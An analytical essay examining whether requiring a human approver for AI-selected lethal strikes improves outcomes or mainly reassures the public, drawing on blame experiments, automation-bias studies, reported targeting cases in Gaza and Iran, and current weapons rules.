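The manual-mode studies support the full idea, since the option of human control lowered the manufacturer's liability. In the triage study, putting the nurse in or on the loop probably reduced blame for the designers and the board. But when tracking and tracing failed, blame for both groups rose and blame for the nurse did not change, so her presence did not shield them from the consequences of their own bad work. Beckers and colleagues found that blame did not shift in either direction as the driver became less able to act.

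Appointing nominal approvers to protect a military's commanders and contractors from blame could therefore fail. If reporters discovered that nobody understood the system, the public might blame the people who bought it as well as the lieutenant who approved the strike.

### Whether it is a mistake to blame her

Most moral philosophers, and most criminal law, accept that people are to blame only for what they could control. Kneer and Christen give the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. If she drives carefully and has her car checked regularly, she is not to blame for the damage. By that standard, people who blame the four-second approver as much as the well-informed one are mistaken, because they are ignoring how much control each had.

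One reply is that she is responsible for accepting the role. Many participants in the driving study wrote that Robyn had made a voluntary commitment by using the car and should have known what it required of her. Lawyers have a similar principle, *actio libera in causa*, under which someone can be guilty of an act she couldn't control if she freely put herself in that position. For example, a driver who chose to get drunk can't excuse a crash by saying he was too drunk to steer.

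The principle applies to the drunk driver because he chose to drink, could foresee the danger and could have taken a taxi. The approver may have had no such choice, foresight or alternative. She may have joined the army years before it bought the drone, and her superiors may have told her that the system was reliable. Refusing the post could end her career, or lead to a charge of disobedience if the order was lawful. The more of these things are true, the less her acceptance of the role can justify blaming her.

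Even where the reply succeeds, the fault is a different one. An approver who knowingly accepts an impossible job is at fault for accepting it, and equally so on a day when the machine happens to pick only good targets. An approver who has a clear picture but doesn't bother to look is at fault for this death. People could blame both equally, but they would need a separate reason for each. The triage study can't show whether participants had such reasons, because it reports their ratings and not their explanations.

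The reply applies even more strongly to whoever decided that four seconds was enough. If the approver is to blame for accepting a job that couldn't be done properly, that person is more to blame for creating it, since they had more time to think about the limit and probably had better information about the system's errors.

Another defence of blaming approvers is that they will be more careful if they expect blame. This makes sense for an approver who has good video but gets bored. It doesn't help one whose video has frozen, because she can't see the man's hat however careful she is. Blaming her might even do harm if the army then believes it has dealt with the problem.

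People also don't have to blame the approver by default, because others may be responsible. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues against Sparrow that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for wrongful killings by autonomous weapons. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, focuses on collective moral responsibility and the design of institutions. He would prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop but thinks some with a human in or on the loop may be acceptable under restrictive conditions. If either is right, the approver's lack of real control is a reason to look for responsibility elsewhere in the organisation.

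Some blame for nominal approvers rests on a defensible view about taking on a job, and some on false beliefs about what the job allows, so it would be premature to call all of it irrational. The clearest mistake would be to learn that an approver could not have known or acted differently, accept that she had no real choice about taking the post, and still blame her just as much. No experiment has yet shown people doing this.

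### From hospitals and roads to war

The findings about drivers apply more directly to a human on the loop than to one in it. If a supervisor on the loop does nothing, the drone fires, just as the car crashes if Robyn does nothing. An approver in the loop can always prevent the strike by letting the four seconds run out. When she can't tell whether the man is the target, refusing protects him, although it may endanger soldiers he was about to attack. If her orders allow her to refuse, people have a better reason to blame her than they had to blame the driver, because they could fairly say that she should not have approved a strike she couldn't check.

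The argument about accepting the role works differently in the military. Robyn could have bought another car, but soldiers can't pick their equipment and have limited freedom to pick their posts. If people blame drivers mainly for what they chose, they should blame military approvers less. They may not, because the public also expects more of soldiers, who have training and the authority to kill. Loyalty could matter too. People sympathise with a patient who dies in hospital, but they may excuse an officer on their own side for the death of a foreign stranger, or not ask who was responsible.

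A more basic difference is how much the public learns. Participants in experiments read a clear description of the approver's role. Citizens may hear only that "a human approved the strike", since armies have good reasons to keep the details of targeting secret. People might fully take into account an approver's lack of control when they know about it, and still react to nominal oversight as if it were real because nobody has told them. Until somebody leaked the details, public support for the army would be the same whether people didn't know about the lack of control or didn't care about it.

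An experiment could tell them apart. *Who is controlling whom* describes a suitable scenario, in which a drone apparently carrying a bomb flies towards a stadium. An AI defence system picks a place to bring it down, where the bomb will probably explode on the ground and may kill people. A human operator can confirm the choice or veto it and pick another site. Researchers could give one group the original description, tell a second that the operator has a minute and a detailed map, tell a third that she has four seconds and a score, and give a fourth a version with no operator. Each group would rate the system, then learn that the drone was brought down at the wrong site and the explosion killed a family, and then rate how much everyone involved was to blame.

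If people are insensitive to control, an operator with four seconds should raise acceptance, and attract blame, about as much as one with a minute. If people instead assume the operator has adequate control when they lack details, the plain description should get about the same ratings as the operator with a minute, and support should drop once people learn that the operator has only four seconds.

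## How much human approvers change lethal decisions

The outcome claim is that approvers change few lethal decisions in practice. We can test it by measuring an approver's effect as the difference between what the machine proposed and what the military then did. That difference consists of the wrongful strikes she stops and the correct strikes she vetoes.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a machine proposes N strikes, and a share e of them (the error rate) is wrong, for instance because the target is a bystander. The approver vetoes a share d of the wrong proposals (her detection rate) and a share f of the correct ones (her false-veto rate). Then:

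- Wrongful strikes carried out = N × e × (1 − d)
- Correct strikes lost = N × (1 − e) × f

The next table applies these formulas to four imaginary approvers, who each receive 100 proposals, 10 of them wrong. The figures don't describe any real weapon.

| Approver | d | f | Wrongful strikes carried out | Correct strikes lost | Total vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
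| Notices little | 0.1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Reviews carefully | 0.6 | 0.05 | 4 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Vetoes a tenth at random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

The careful approver and the random one veto almost the same number of strikes, but the careful one prevents six wrongful attacks and the random one prevents one. So a high number of vetoes doesn't prove that a review is good.

The value of review also depends on how often the machine is wrong. If only 1 proposal in 100 is wrong, the careful approver stops an average of 0.6 wrongful strikes and almost 5 correct ones for every 100 proposals. Her vetoes do more good than harm only if a wrongful strike is at least eight times as bad as blocking a correct one. Many people would accept that weighting, since a commander can often attack a missed target later, though the target may kill someone in the meantime.

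An army could improve its review and still kill more bystanders if it also proposes more strikes. If better software lets it propose 1,000 strikes instead of 100, with the same error rate, the careful approver lets through 40 wrongful strikes. An approver who approved all of the original 100 would have let through only 10.

This measure leaves out any effect that having an approver has before a proposal reaches her. For example, engineers who expect someone to check each target may set a stricter threshold for proposing one. The measure also compares the approver with an unchecked machine, not with humans who choose targets without a machine.

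### Automation bias

The detection rate depends partly on whether an approver trusts her own judgment when the machine contradicts it. Automation bias can lower the rate by leading her to approve a strike on a man because the screen shows a 91 per cent match, although she can see his yellow hat. It can also lead her to overlook a child beside him because the software drew no box around the child. Relying on an accurate machine is usually sensible, so the habit can grow strongest where errors are rare and approvers get little practice at spotting them.

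*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured how readily people give up their own judgment in a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they said which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

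| | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People usually switched to the robot's answer when it disagreed with them, and almost never changed their answer when it agreed. Switching was usually a mistake. The robot disagreed at random, and people's initial answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, so the robot was wrong in about 70 per cent of its disagreements.

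As a rough estimate, someone who would recognise 72 per cent of a machine's errors on her own but gives way in 58 per cent of disagreements would catch only about 30 per cent of the errors. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because participants gave up correct answers less readily than wrong ones. They were also less willing to change their minds when they had first seen civilians, which is encouraging because an approver's most important job is to object when the machine marks a civilian as an enemy.

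Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real targeting. Participants had to judge the images from memory. They rated their initial confidence at only about 55 out of 100, and in the online experiment they thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Deferring to a partner who seems more capable is reasonable when you are nearly guessing. But the robot had told them that it could be wrong. They never learned which answers were correct, so they could not discover how bad its advice was.

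The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, people changed their identification in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65.1 per cent of those with a machine that only displayed text. A plain targeting screen might therefore be nearly as persuasive as a humanoid robot.

### Four seconds or fifteen

People should defer to software more when they have less time. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies that suggest this. Rieger and Manzey gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to check X-ray images of luggage. Time pressure hurt their performance with or without software's help, and they agreed with many of the software's wrong recommendations. Tatasciore and Loft had participants accept or reject software's choice of unmanned vehicle for a mission.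 Participants noticed fewer of the software's errors when they had 12 seconds than 25.

Salatino and colleagues' results don't show the same thing in the military, although the researchers expected them to. They had 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators. In each trial, participants read about the enemies present and the risks to allies, civilians and infrastructure, and had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. In some trials, an AI system also gave a recommendation.

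Participants attacked in 96 per cent of trials where an attack was clearly justified, 2 per cent where it clearly was not, and 60 per cent where they faced a moral dilemma. The researchers report that neither the time limit nor the AI affected these rates.

This is only weak evidence that operators resist a machine's influence. If the AI recommended attacking in some dilemmas and holding fire in others, participants could have followed it often without changing their overall attack rate. The paper doesn't report how accurate the AI was or how often participants agreed with it. The sample was also small, and judging by the published statistics, the analysis of attacks covered only about 28 people.

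Participants did feel less responsible when they had the AI or less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and 73 with a 15-second limit and 71 with a 4-second limit. Salatino and colleagues take the effect of time pressure as support for the idea that such pressure leads to overreliance, but people can feel less responsible for a decision they still make themselves.

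### Advice from robots and from people

A human approver may defer to human colleagues as readily as to a machine. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) reports a field study of 62 US military cadets who worked with an adviser for three months in a realistic command simulation. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then faced a written dilemma with five options, ranging from saving civilians by sacrificing all the soldiers to the reverse.

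After the cadets had answered, a robot or human adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Nearly half of each group changed their answer: 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original answer.

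No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds on reflection. Following the advice also wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the dilemma had no correct answer. Still, the similar results suggest that some of what looks like automation bias is ordinary deference to a colleague. An approver reviewing a human analyst's targets might do no better, although an analyst could not produce nearly as many.

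These cadets reacted strongly when they heard the arguments against an attack in the second round of advice. An approver whose screen displays only the evidence for an attack would not see those arguments.

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known account of hurried review comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. He relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. The officers said the main check was that the target was a man, and that the army had relied on Lavender after a manual review of a sample found it right about 90 per cent of the time.

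The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition.

If the officers' account is accurate, the software's error rate was about 10 per cent, and reviewers can't have caught much more than the share of errors that involved women. Checking a target's sex doesn't reveal that the software has mistaken a male police officer or aid worker for a fighter. If women made up a tenth of the people wrongly marked, reviewers would have missed nine in ten errors.

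The army's denial and the officers' account could both be true, because the denial describes what analysts had to do and the officers described what they did. But the officers were anonymous, and six people can't show how typical their experience was. They also gave no number of vetoes. A strike involves later decisions about where and how to attack, so the 20 seconds spent on a person's identity may not be all the human attention it received.

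### Thousands of targets in Iran

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. After three weeks, the American campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a Washington research centre's estimate reported by Al-Monitor (2026).

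The pace of the strikes isn't enough to work out how long anyone spent reviewing each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once. If 50 reviewers each worked for 12 hours, they could spend 36 minutes on every target. Planners may also have prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small", and that mistakes will follow. He gave no figure. Defense One (2026) warned in March that the Pentagon's push for speed threatened to overwhelm its planners' ability to validate data. These are informed judgments about the risk, but neither measures how many errors approvers caught.

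The war's most notorious mistake happened on the first day, when a missile hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian authorities put it at at least 175. The school stood on land that once belonged to a neighbouring naval base. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a report that American officers created the strike's coordinates from outdated military intelligence.

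The public evidence doesn't establish that the Minab school strike was a case of humans trusting a machine too much, though people often present it as one. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the claim in its headline to sources, and GZERO Media observes that AI attracts blame even when there is no evidence that anyone used it. Other reports mention overreliance on AI. As of late November 2026, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry.

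Minab is more useful as evidence that reviewers need current information. Satellite images showed that the school had new walls and its own entrance, but reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target, as Semafor explains. An extra hour with the same file would not have helped them. An approver who relies on the same wrong data as the machine will almost never catch the error, however careful she is.

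According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an intelligence analyst noticed the change and flagged the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people who chose the targets because the military's systems didn't communicate with each other. The analyst had the right information and enough time, but no way to affect the strike.

An earlier case shows more clearly how a machine's detection can lead to an attack that a human approves. In 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an early version of Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm workers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected.

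The commander had full authority to refuse, but he would probably never have considered the vehicle without the machine. If Barakat is right, the machine's suggestion was a false alarm, and two people died because the commander approved it instead of correcting it.

### What outsiders can't calculate

Measuring an approver's effect requires knowing how many strikes the machine proposed, how many the approver vetoed, and how many of the vetoed and how many of the approved proposals were wrong. No published account from Gaza or Iran gives these numbers. Al-Monitor reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran, and Shabibi notes that the number of earlier American strikes that used Maven remains classified.

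*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. That total does not show how often an officer was approving the machine's decision, because "supported" could mean that the software found the target or that it only displayed a target an officer had chosen.

News reports also make approvers look worse than they are. Journalists investigate strikes that kill the wrong people, because those leave graves and witnesses. If an officer recognises that a proposed target is a school and rejects it, there is no strike and the public probably never hears of it. Armies have an incentive to make approvers look better than they are, since they benefit if people believe that their reviews are thorough.

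It is therefore plausible that human approvers change few lethal decisions when review is hurried, but this is unproven for review in general. The experiments suggest that people often defer to a machine, and the officers' account from Gaza suggests that at least some approvers had no time to do otherwise. Neither source measures how many decisions a typical approver changes.

### How approvers can matter

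Even an approver who never vetoes a strike can slow an attack. Ten approvers who spend three minutes on each target can approve at most 2,400 in a 12-hour shift, compared with 21,600 if they spend 20 seconds. When the machine proposes more strikes than they can handle, slower review prevents some wrongful strikes because fewer strikes take place, even if the approvers detect no errors. It prevents correct strikes in the same proportion, and a commander who dislikes the delay can shorten the reviews.

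Approvers may also catch gross errors that a machine misses. The Belgian participants almost never attacked when the screen showed no enemies or an excessive risk to civilians. The facts in that task were clearer than they often are in real surveillance, but some real errors are also easy to see. For example, anyone who compared a recent picture of the Minab site with an old one could have seen that it had changed.

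Counting the mistaken strikes an approver stops understates the value of stopping those that would kill many people. An approver who misses nine mistaken attacks on single men but stops one on a school catches 10 per cent of the errors, yet she may have prevented most of the deaths. An army could therefore give its approvers more time for targets near many civilians.

Finally, a person can refuse for reasons that nobody programmed into the machine. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Petrov could not launch missiles, so he was not strictly an approver, but his judgment stopped the machine's error from going further. The laws of war also give an approver firm grounds to refuse. Human Rights Watch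 points out that attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

Human judgment can also cause the error. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed mistakes by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges. An approver who shares such an assumption won't correct it.

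### Conditions for a review that works

No published study has shown that human review reliably catches a machine's errors in real targeting. The conditions under which it might do so have to be inferred from experiments, known failures and research on oversight in general. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework but do not test it. They argue that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether her interventions work. They also stress that organisations have to provide time and resources.

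| Condition | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The approver has information that the machine lacks | At Minab, reviewers with the same outdated data had little reason to doubt the target |
| She has enough time | In Tatasciore and Loft's study, people caught fewer errors in 12 seconds than in 25 |
| She can form a confident judgment of her own | In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, people who resisted the robot had begun with a confidence of about 66 out of 100, and those who gave way with about 50 |
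| Her objection can stop the strike | The analyst who flagged the Minab site in 2019 had no effect on the attack |
| She learns whether earlier decisions were right | Holbrook and colleagues' participants got no feedback and kept trusting random advice |

Time is the only one of these conditions that an experiment varied directly, and that experiment did not involve killing. Confident people may have resisted the robot because they had seen the image more clearly, in which case making approvers feel more confident would not help. The feedback condition is inferred from a study in which nobody received feedback.

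Software could help with the first condition. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt users to get newer images. An approver who sees that a picture is ten years old has a reason to refuse, regardless of how well she reads pictures.

Feedback requires staff to investigate strikes afterwards, and the United States has been cutting them. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025 and lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force. The programme had also called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, which could have given approvers independent information. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly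 have reduced the number of civilians harmed. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the command in charge of the Iran war had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one.

Airport security services already insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners check, and record how many the screeners notice. An army could plant false targets in the same way to measure how often its approvers catch them, as long as the software ensured that approving one never led to a shot. Mixing in targets that analysts had already verified would also show how often approvers reject valid ones. If approvers passed nearly all the false targets, the army would know before anyone died that its review was failing.

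## Whether requiring a human approver serves moral intuitions more than outcomes

Current rules mostly call for human judgment or control without setting a standard for it, so critics suspect that the rules reassure the public more than they protect civilians. The rules do not require an army, for example, to plant false targets to test the people who approve its strikes.

### What current rules ask of the human

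The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human to approve each attack. The research centre CNAS (2023) notes that the Pentagon kept the quoted phrase unchanged from the 2012 version. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new directive a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the old one.

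Some provisions are more specific. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and give clear feedback on the system's status. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input. These provisions would probably prohibit a drone that hides from its operator that the video feed has frozen, but not one that gives her four seconds to decide.

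A human approver can also reduce the scrutiny that a weapon receives. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected, doesn't need these reviews. Its software may find targets and show them to the operator, as long as she controls the decision to select them. If the Pentagon counts pressing a button within four seconds as selecting a target, adding a nominal approver would exempt the weapon from both reviews, though it would still have to pass the directive's tests. The directive covers only weapons, so it probably doesn't apply to software such as Maven when it only recommends targets.

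The American rules may soon change. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but the government had published no new version by late September (Tan, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*).

Also in June, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify more of what the phrase requires. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that human operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that controllers would have to receive adequate monitoring data. The military would also keep records of how each system selected its targets, and a central file of failures and near misses. If near misses included bad targets that an approver rejected,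 that file could provide some of the missing evidence on how many errors approvers catch.

Government experts at the United Nations spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). An earlier draft, *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The July 2026 draft listed specific measures for achieving it, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) welcomed as practical guidance.

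On the last day of talks in September, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed, according to a Washington Post report relayed by both Tan and *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026). One would have required humans to review AI-selected targets before a strike, and another would have required the weapons to work predictably and reliably. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

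The experts' chair told a later United Nations meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. The report still refers to human judgment and control, but according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that these references create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control. Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

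Those negotiations have not begun. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and countries agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, objects that this gives both Russia and the United States a veto over any move towards binding rules. He favours a treaty, but his reading of the wording seems right, since one country can block a consensus.

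A supplier can also try to set limits by contract. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused the Pentagon's demand to allow any lawful use of its models, because it wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that take humans out of the loop. If the company interpreted "fully autonomous" literally, the exclusion would not cover a weapon with a nominal approver, because a human would still be in the loop. Amodei's objection would still apply, though, because four seconds of review do little to make an unreliable model safe.

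### Which wording a nominal approver would satisfy

Support for meaningful human control is so broad that some lawyers think the principle already binds every country. In *A Meaningful Floor for Meaningful Human Control*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof explains that the principle gained this support by leaving its requirements unsettled. The Czech Republic, for example, endorsed the principle but said the hard part would be establishing what it entails.

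The table takes an approver who has four seconds and sees only a box around a figure, and asks which requirements she would meet.

| Requirement | Would she satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| A human authorises each attack | Yes |
| A human reviews AI-selected targets before a strike (removed from the UN text) | Yes, unless the rule sets a minimum standard of review |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (US policy) | Unclear, because "appropriate" has no clear definition |
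| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data (Senate draft) | Probably not |
| A human gives informed approval to each action (a strict reading of meaningful human control) | No |

The last row depends mostly on the word "informed". Press accounts of the UN requirement for human review included no such word, so dropping the requirement may have harmed civilians less than the headlines suggested. The requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable may have been the greater loss, since it would have constrained the machine whether or not a human approved its targets.

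Crootof sees some benefit in vague wording when countries are trying to agree on rules for a new technology. But she argues that, at a minimum, nobody should interpret meaningful human control in a way that weakens the existing duties to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Suppose a defence system must wait for human approval before shooting down a missile heading for a hospital, and the delay lets the missile through. The approval requirement has kept a human in control but made civilians less safe, so Crootof's minimum would count against applying it there.

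### The argument and its premises

The case against a bare requirement, one that demands an approver but sets no standard for her work, has four main premises:

1. Adding a human approver makes the public more willing to accept a lethal machine.
2. The public does not check how much control the approver has.
3. Approvers, as armies employ them, change few lethal decisions.
4. A bare requirement leaves armies free to go on employing them in that way.

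If all four premises are true, merely requiring a human approver makes a lethal machine more acceptable without making it much safer. If blaming the approver also reduces blame for the people who designed and deployed the machine, the requirement shields them when a strike goes wrong.

The wording of current rules confirms the fourth premise. Surveys and experiments modestly support the first, but no published experiment has directly tested the second. The third is plausible for hurried reviews, but nobody outside the military can measure it. Experiments on the fifth have had conflicting results.

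The argument also assumes that armies will use their freedom to appoint nominal approvers. Speed gives them a reason to. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this concern at a hearing in Washington in September. But commanders also have reasons to want a good review, since a missile that kills a farm worker has missed its target and may turn his village against them. The balance between these pressures probably varies by army and by war.

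Even an approver who changes no decisions can affect how many people die, because her presence may persuade politicians to allow a machine that chooses targets. Suppose an army without the machine carries out 200 strikes a year and kills the wrong person in 20 of them. Parliament would ban the machine if it acted alone but permits it with an approver. The army then carries out 1,000 strikes a year and kills the wrong person in 50. Her presence has therefore led to 30 more mistaken deaths a year, even though the error rate has halved from 10 to 5 per cent. A full count would also include any lives the extra strikes saved by preventing worse attacks.

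### Green and the charge of humanwashing

Ben Green made a similar argument about civilian government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Wilson and colleagues draw on in their paper about humanwashing. Green thinks these policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He adds that the policies also do harm by giving agencies a loophole to adopt flawed algorithms and escape responsibility for the damage.

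Wilson and colleagues compare humanwashing to greenwashing, in which a company advertises its environmental virtues but omits its pollution. A humanwashed product comes with the reassurance that a human is in the loop, but no explanation of what that person can do.

Some laws and proposals would give a company a reason to add a person to its process whether or not that person was useful. European data-protection law gives people certain rights only if a decision about them rests solely on automated processing. The European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. British regulators have tried to address this problem by insisting that human input be meaningful, but Wilson and colleagues find that developers and academics rarely explain how to achieve that. The Pentagon's lighter review of semi-autonomous weapons creates a similar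 incentive.

Better machines may not solve the problem. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They did worse in decision tasks and when the AI was better than the human. When the human was better, the two together outperformed either alone.

If targeting follows the same pattern, approvers will add less accuracy as the software improves, and may eventually reduce it. Even then, they would not necessarily be harmful, because wrongly vetoing a strike usually does less damage than wrongly allowing one.

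Neither Green nor Wilson and colleagues tested whether the label changes public opinion, so their arguments support the third and fourth premises more than the first two. They also wrote mainly about civilian systems. A person who loses a benefit because of an algorithm can appeal, and a court may then discover that the official in charge never looked at the file. Weak oversight is harder to expose in war, because someone killed in a drone strike can't appeal and the army may keep the records secret. This makes Green's worry more serious in war.

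### Two drones that kill the same number of bystanders

Defenders of human approval can challenge this argument at several points.

| Step in the argument | Reply |
|---|---|
| The public does not check for control (premise 2) | People assume the control is real and would withdraw their support if they learned otherwise |
| Approvers who change few decisions add little of value | A human decision to kill has moral worth apart from its results |
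| Approvers change few decisions (premise 3) | Approvers who expect blame will be more careful |
| The approver is the right person to examine | A commander can exercise control before launch |

To test these replies, imagine two drones, A and B. Each carries out 1,000 strikes in a year, of which 20 kill a bystander by mistake. A strikes without anyone's approval, while a lieutenant approves each of B's strikes. She has four seconds to decide, sees only a box around a figure and has never changed a decision. Anyone who cares only about civilian deaths should be indifferent between the two drones, unless having an approver leads the army to use B more.

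### Trust or indifference

Suppose 40 per cent of the public accepts drone A and 55 per cent accepts drone B. Researchers then explain the lieutenant's working conditions. If support for B drops to 40 per cent, people wanted control and had assumed she provided it. If it stays at 55 per cent, they value her presence for its own sake. If it settles at 48 per cent, each explanation accounts for about half of the gap. Support could even drop below 40 per cent, because people may resent false reassurance more than none.

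This reply implies a different problem with a bare requirement. If people were relying on a false belief about the lieutenant, the requirement never satisfied their moral intuitions and only kept them from noticing that B violated them. The public's moral judgment would then be good but based on bad information, and better information could turn people against nominal oversight.

But the reply doesn't help civilians while the public remains uninformed. The records in the Senate's draft bill could help only if someone outside the military sees them.

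### The moral worth of a human decision

Miller's argument for a human decision does not depend on how often the machine is right. He argues that a machine can't recognise moral considerations as such and can only follow substitutes for them, such as an instruction to shoot at armed figures in light blue uniforms when nobody else is nearby. A human can understand why the people nearby matter. Miller concludes that humans with a moral sense should control such weapons.

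Even if he is right, B is better than A only if the lieutenant acts on moral reasons when she approves a strike. A box around a figure doesn't tell her whether the man is surrendering or is a farmer on his way home, so she can hardly act on such reasons and relies instead on the same substitute as the machine.

A third drone, C, has an approver who sees a minute of clear video of each target and considers whether killing that man is justified. C also kills 20 bystanders, because the evidence in those cases would have misled anyone. If a human decision has moral worth apart from its results, C's approvals have that worth and B's have almost none. The reply is therefore a good defence of C, but it doesn't support a requirement that B would satisfy. Miller's own conditions support this conclusion, since he wants armies to design the approver's job and equipment so that she can exercise moral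 judgment responsibly.

The lieutenant makes a moral decision about whether to do the job, because she could refuse to take part in any killing. Once she has decided to do it, she has no further moral decision to make about the particular man in the box.

If C killed 25 bystanders and A killed 20, even a preference for C would mean accepting five more deaths so that a human could decide. Many people would probably not accept that, judging by how many Americans in the Nigerian-village experiment chose the autonomous drone when it was the safer option.

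### Whether expecting blame makes approvers careful

A simple calculation shows when expecting blame would improve an approver's decisions. Let p be the probability that a proposed target is wrong, and let B be the blame she expects for approving a wrong target, measured against the blame for refusing a valid one, which counts as 1. Then:

- Expected blame if she approves = p × B
- Expected blame if she refuses = 1 − p

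She avoids more blame by refusing whenever p is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + B).

The lieutenant who approves drone B's strikes knows only the overall error rate, so p is 2 per cent for every target. She does best to approve every target if a wrongful strike would bring her less than 49 times as much blame as a wrongful refusal, and to refuse every target if it would bring her more. Changing how much blame she faces can therefore change whether she approves all the targets or none, but it can't make her able to identify the 20 bystanders.

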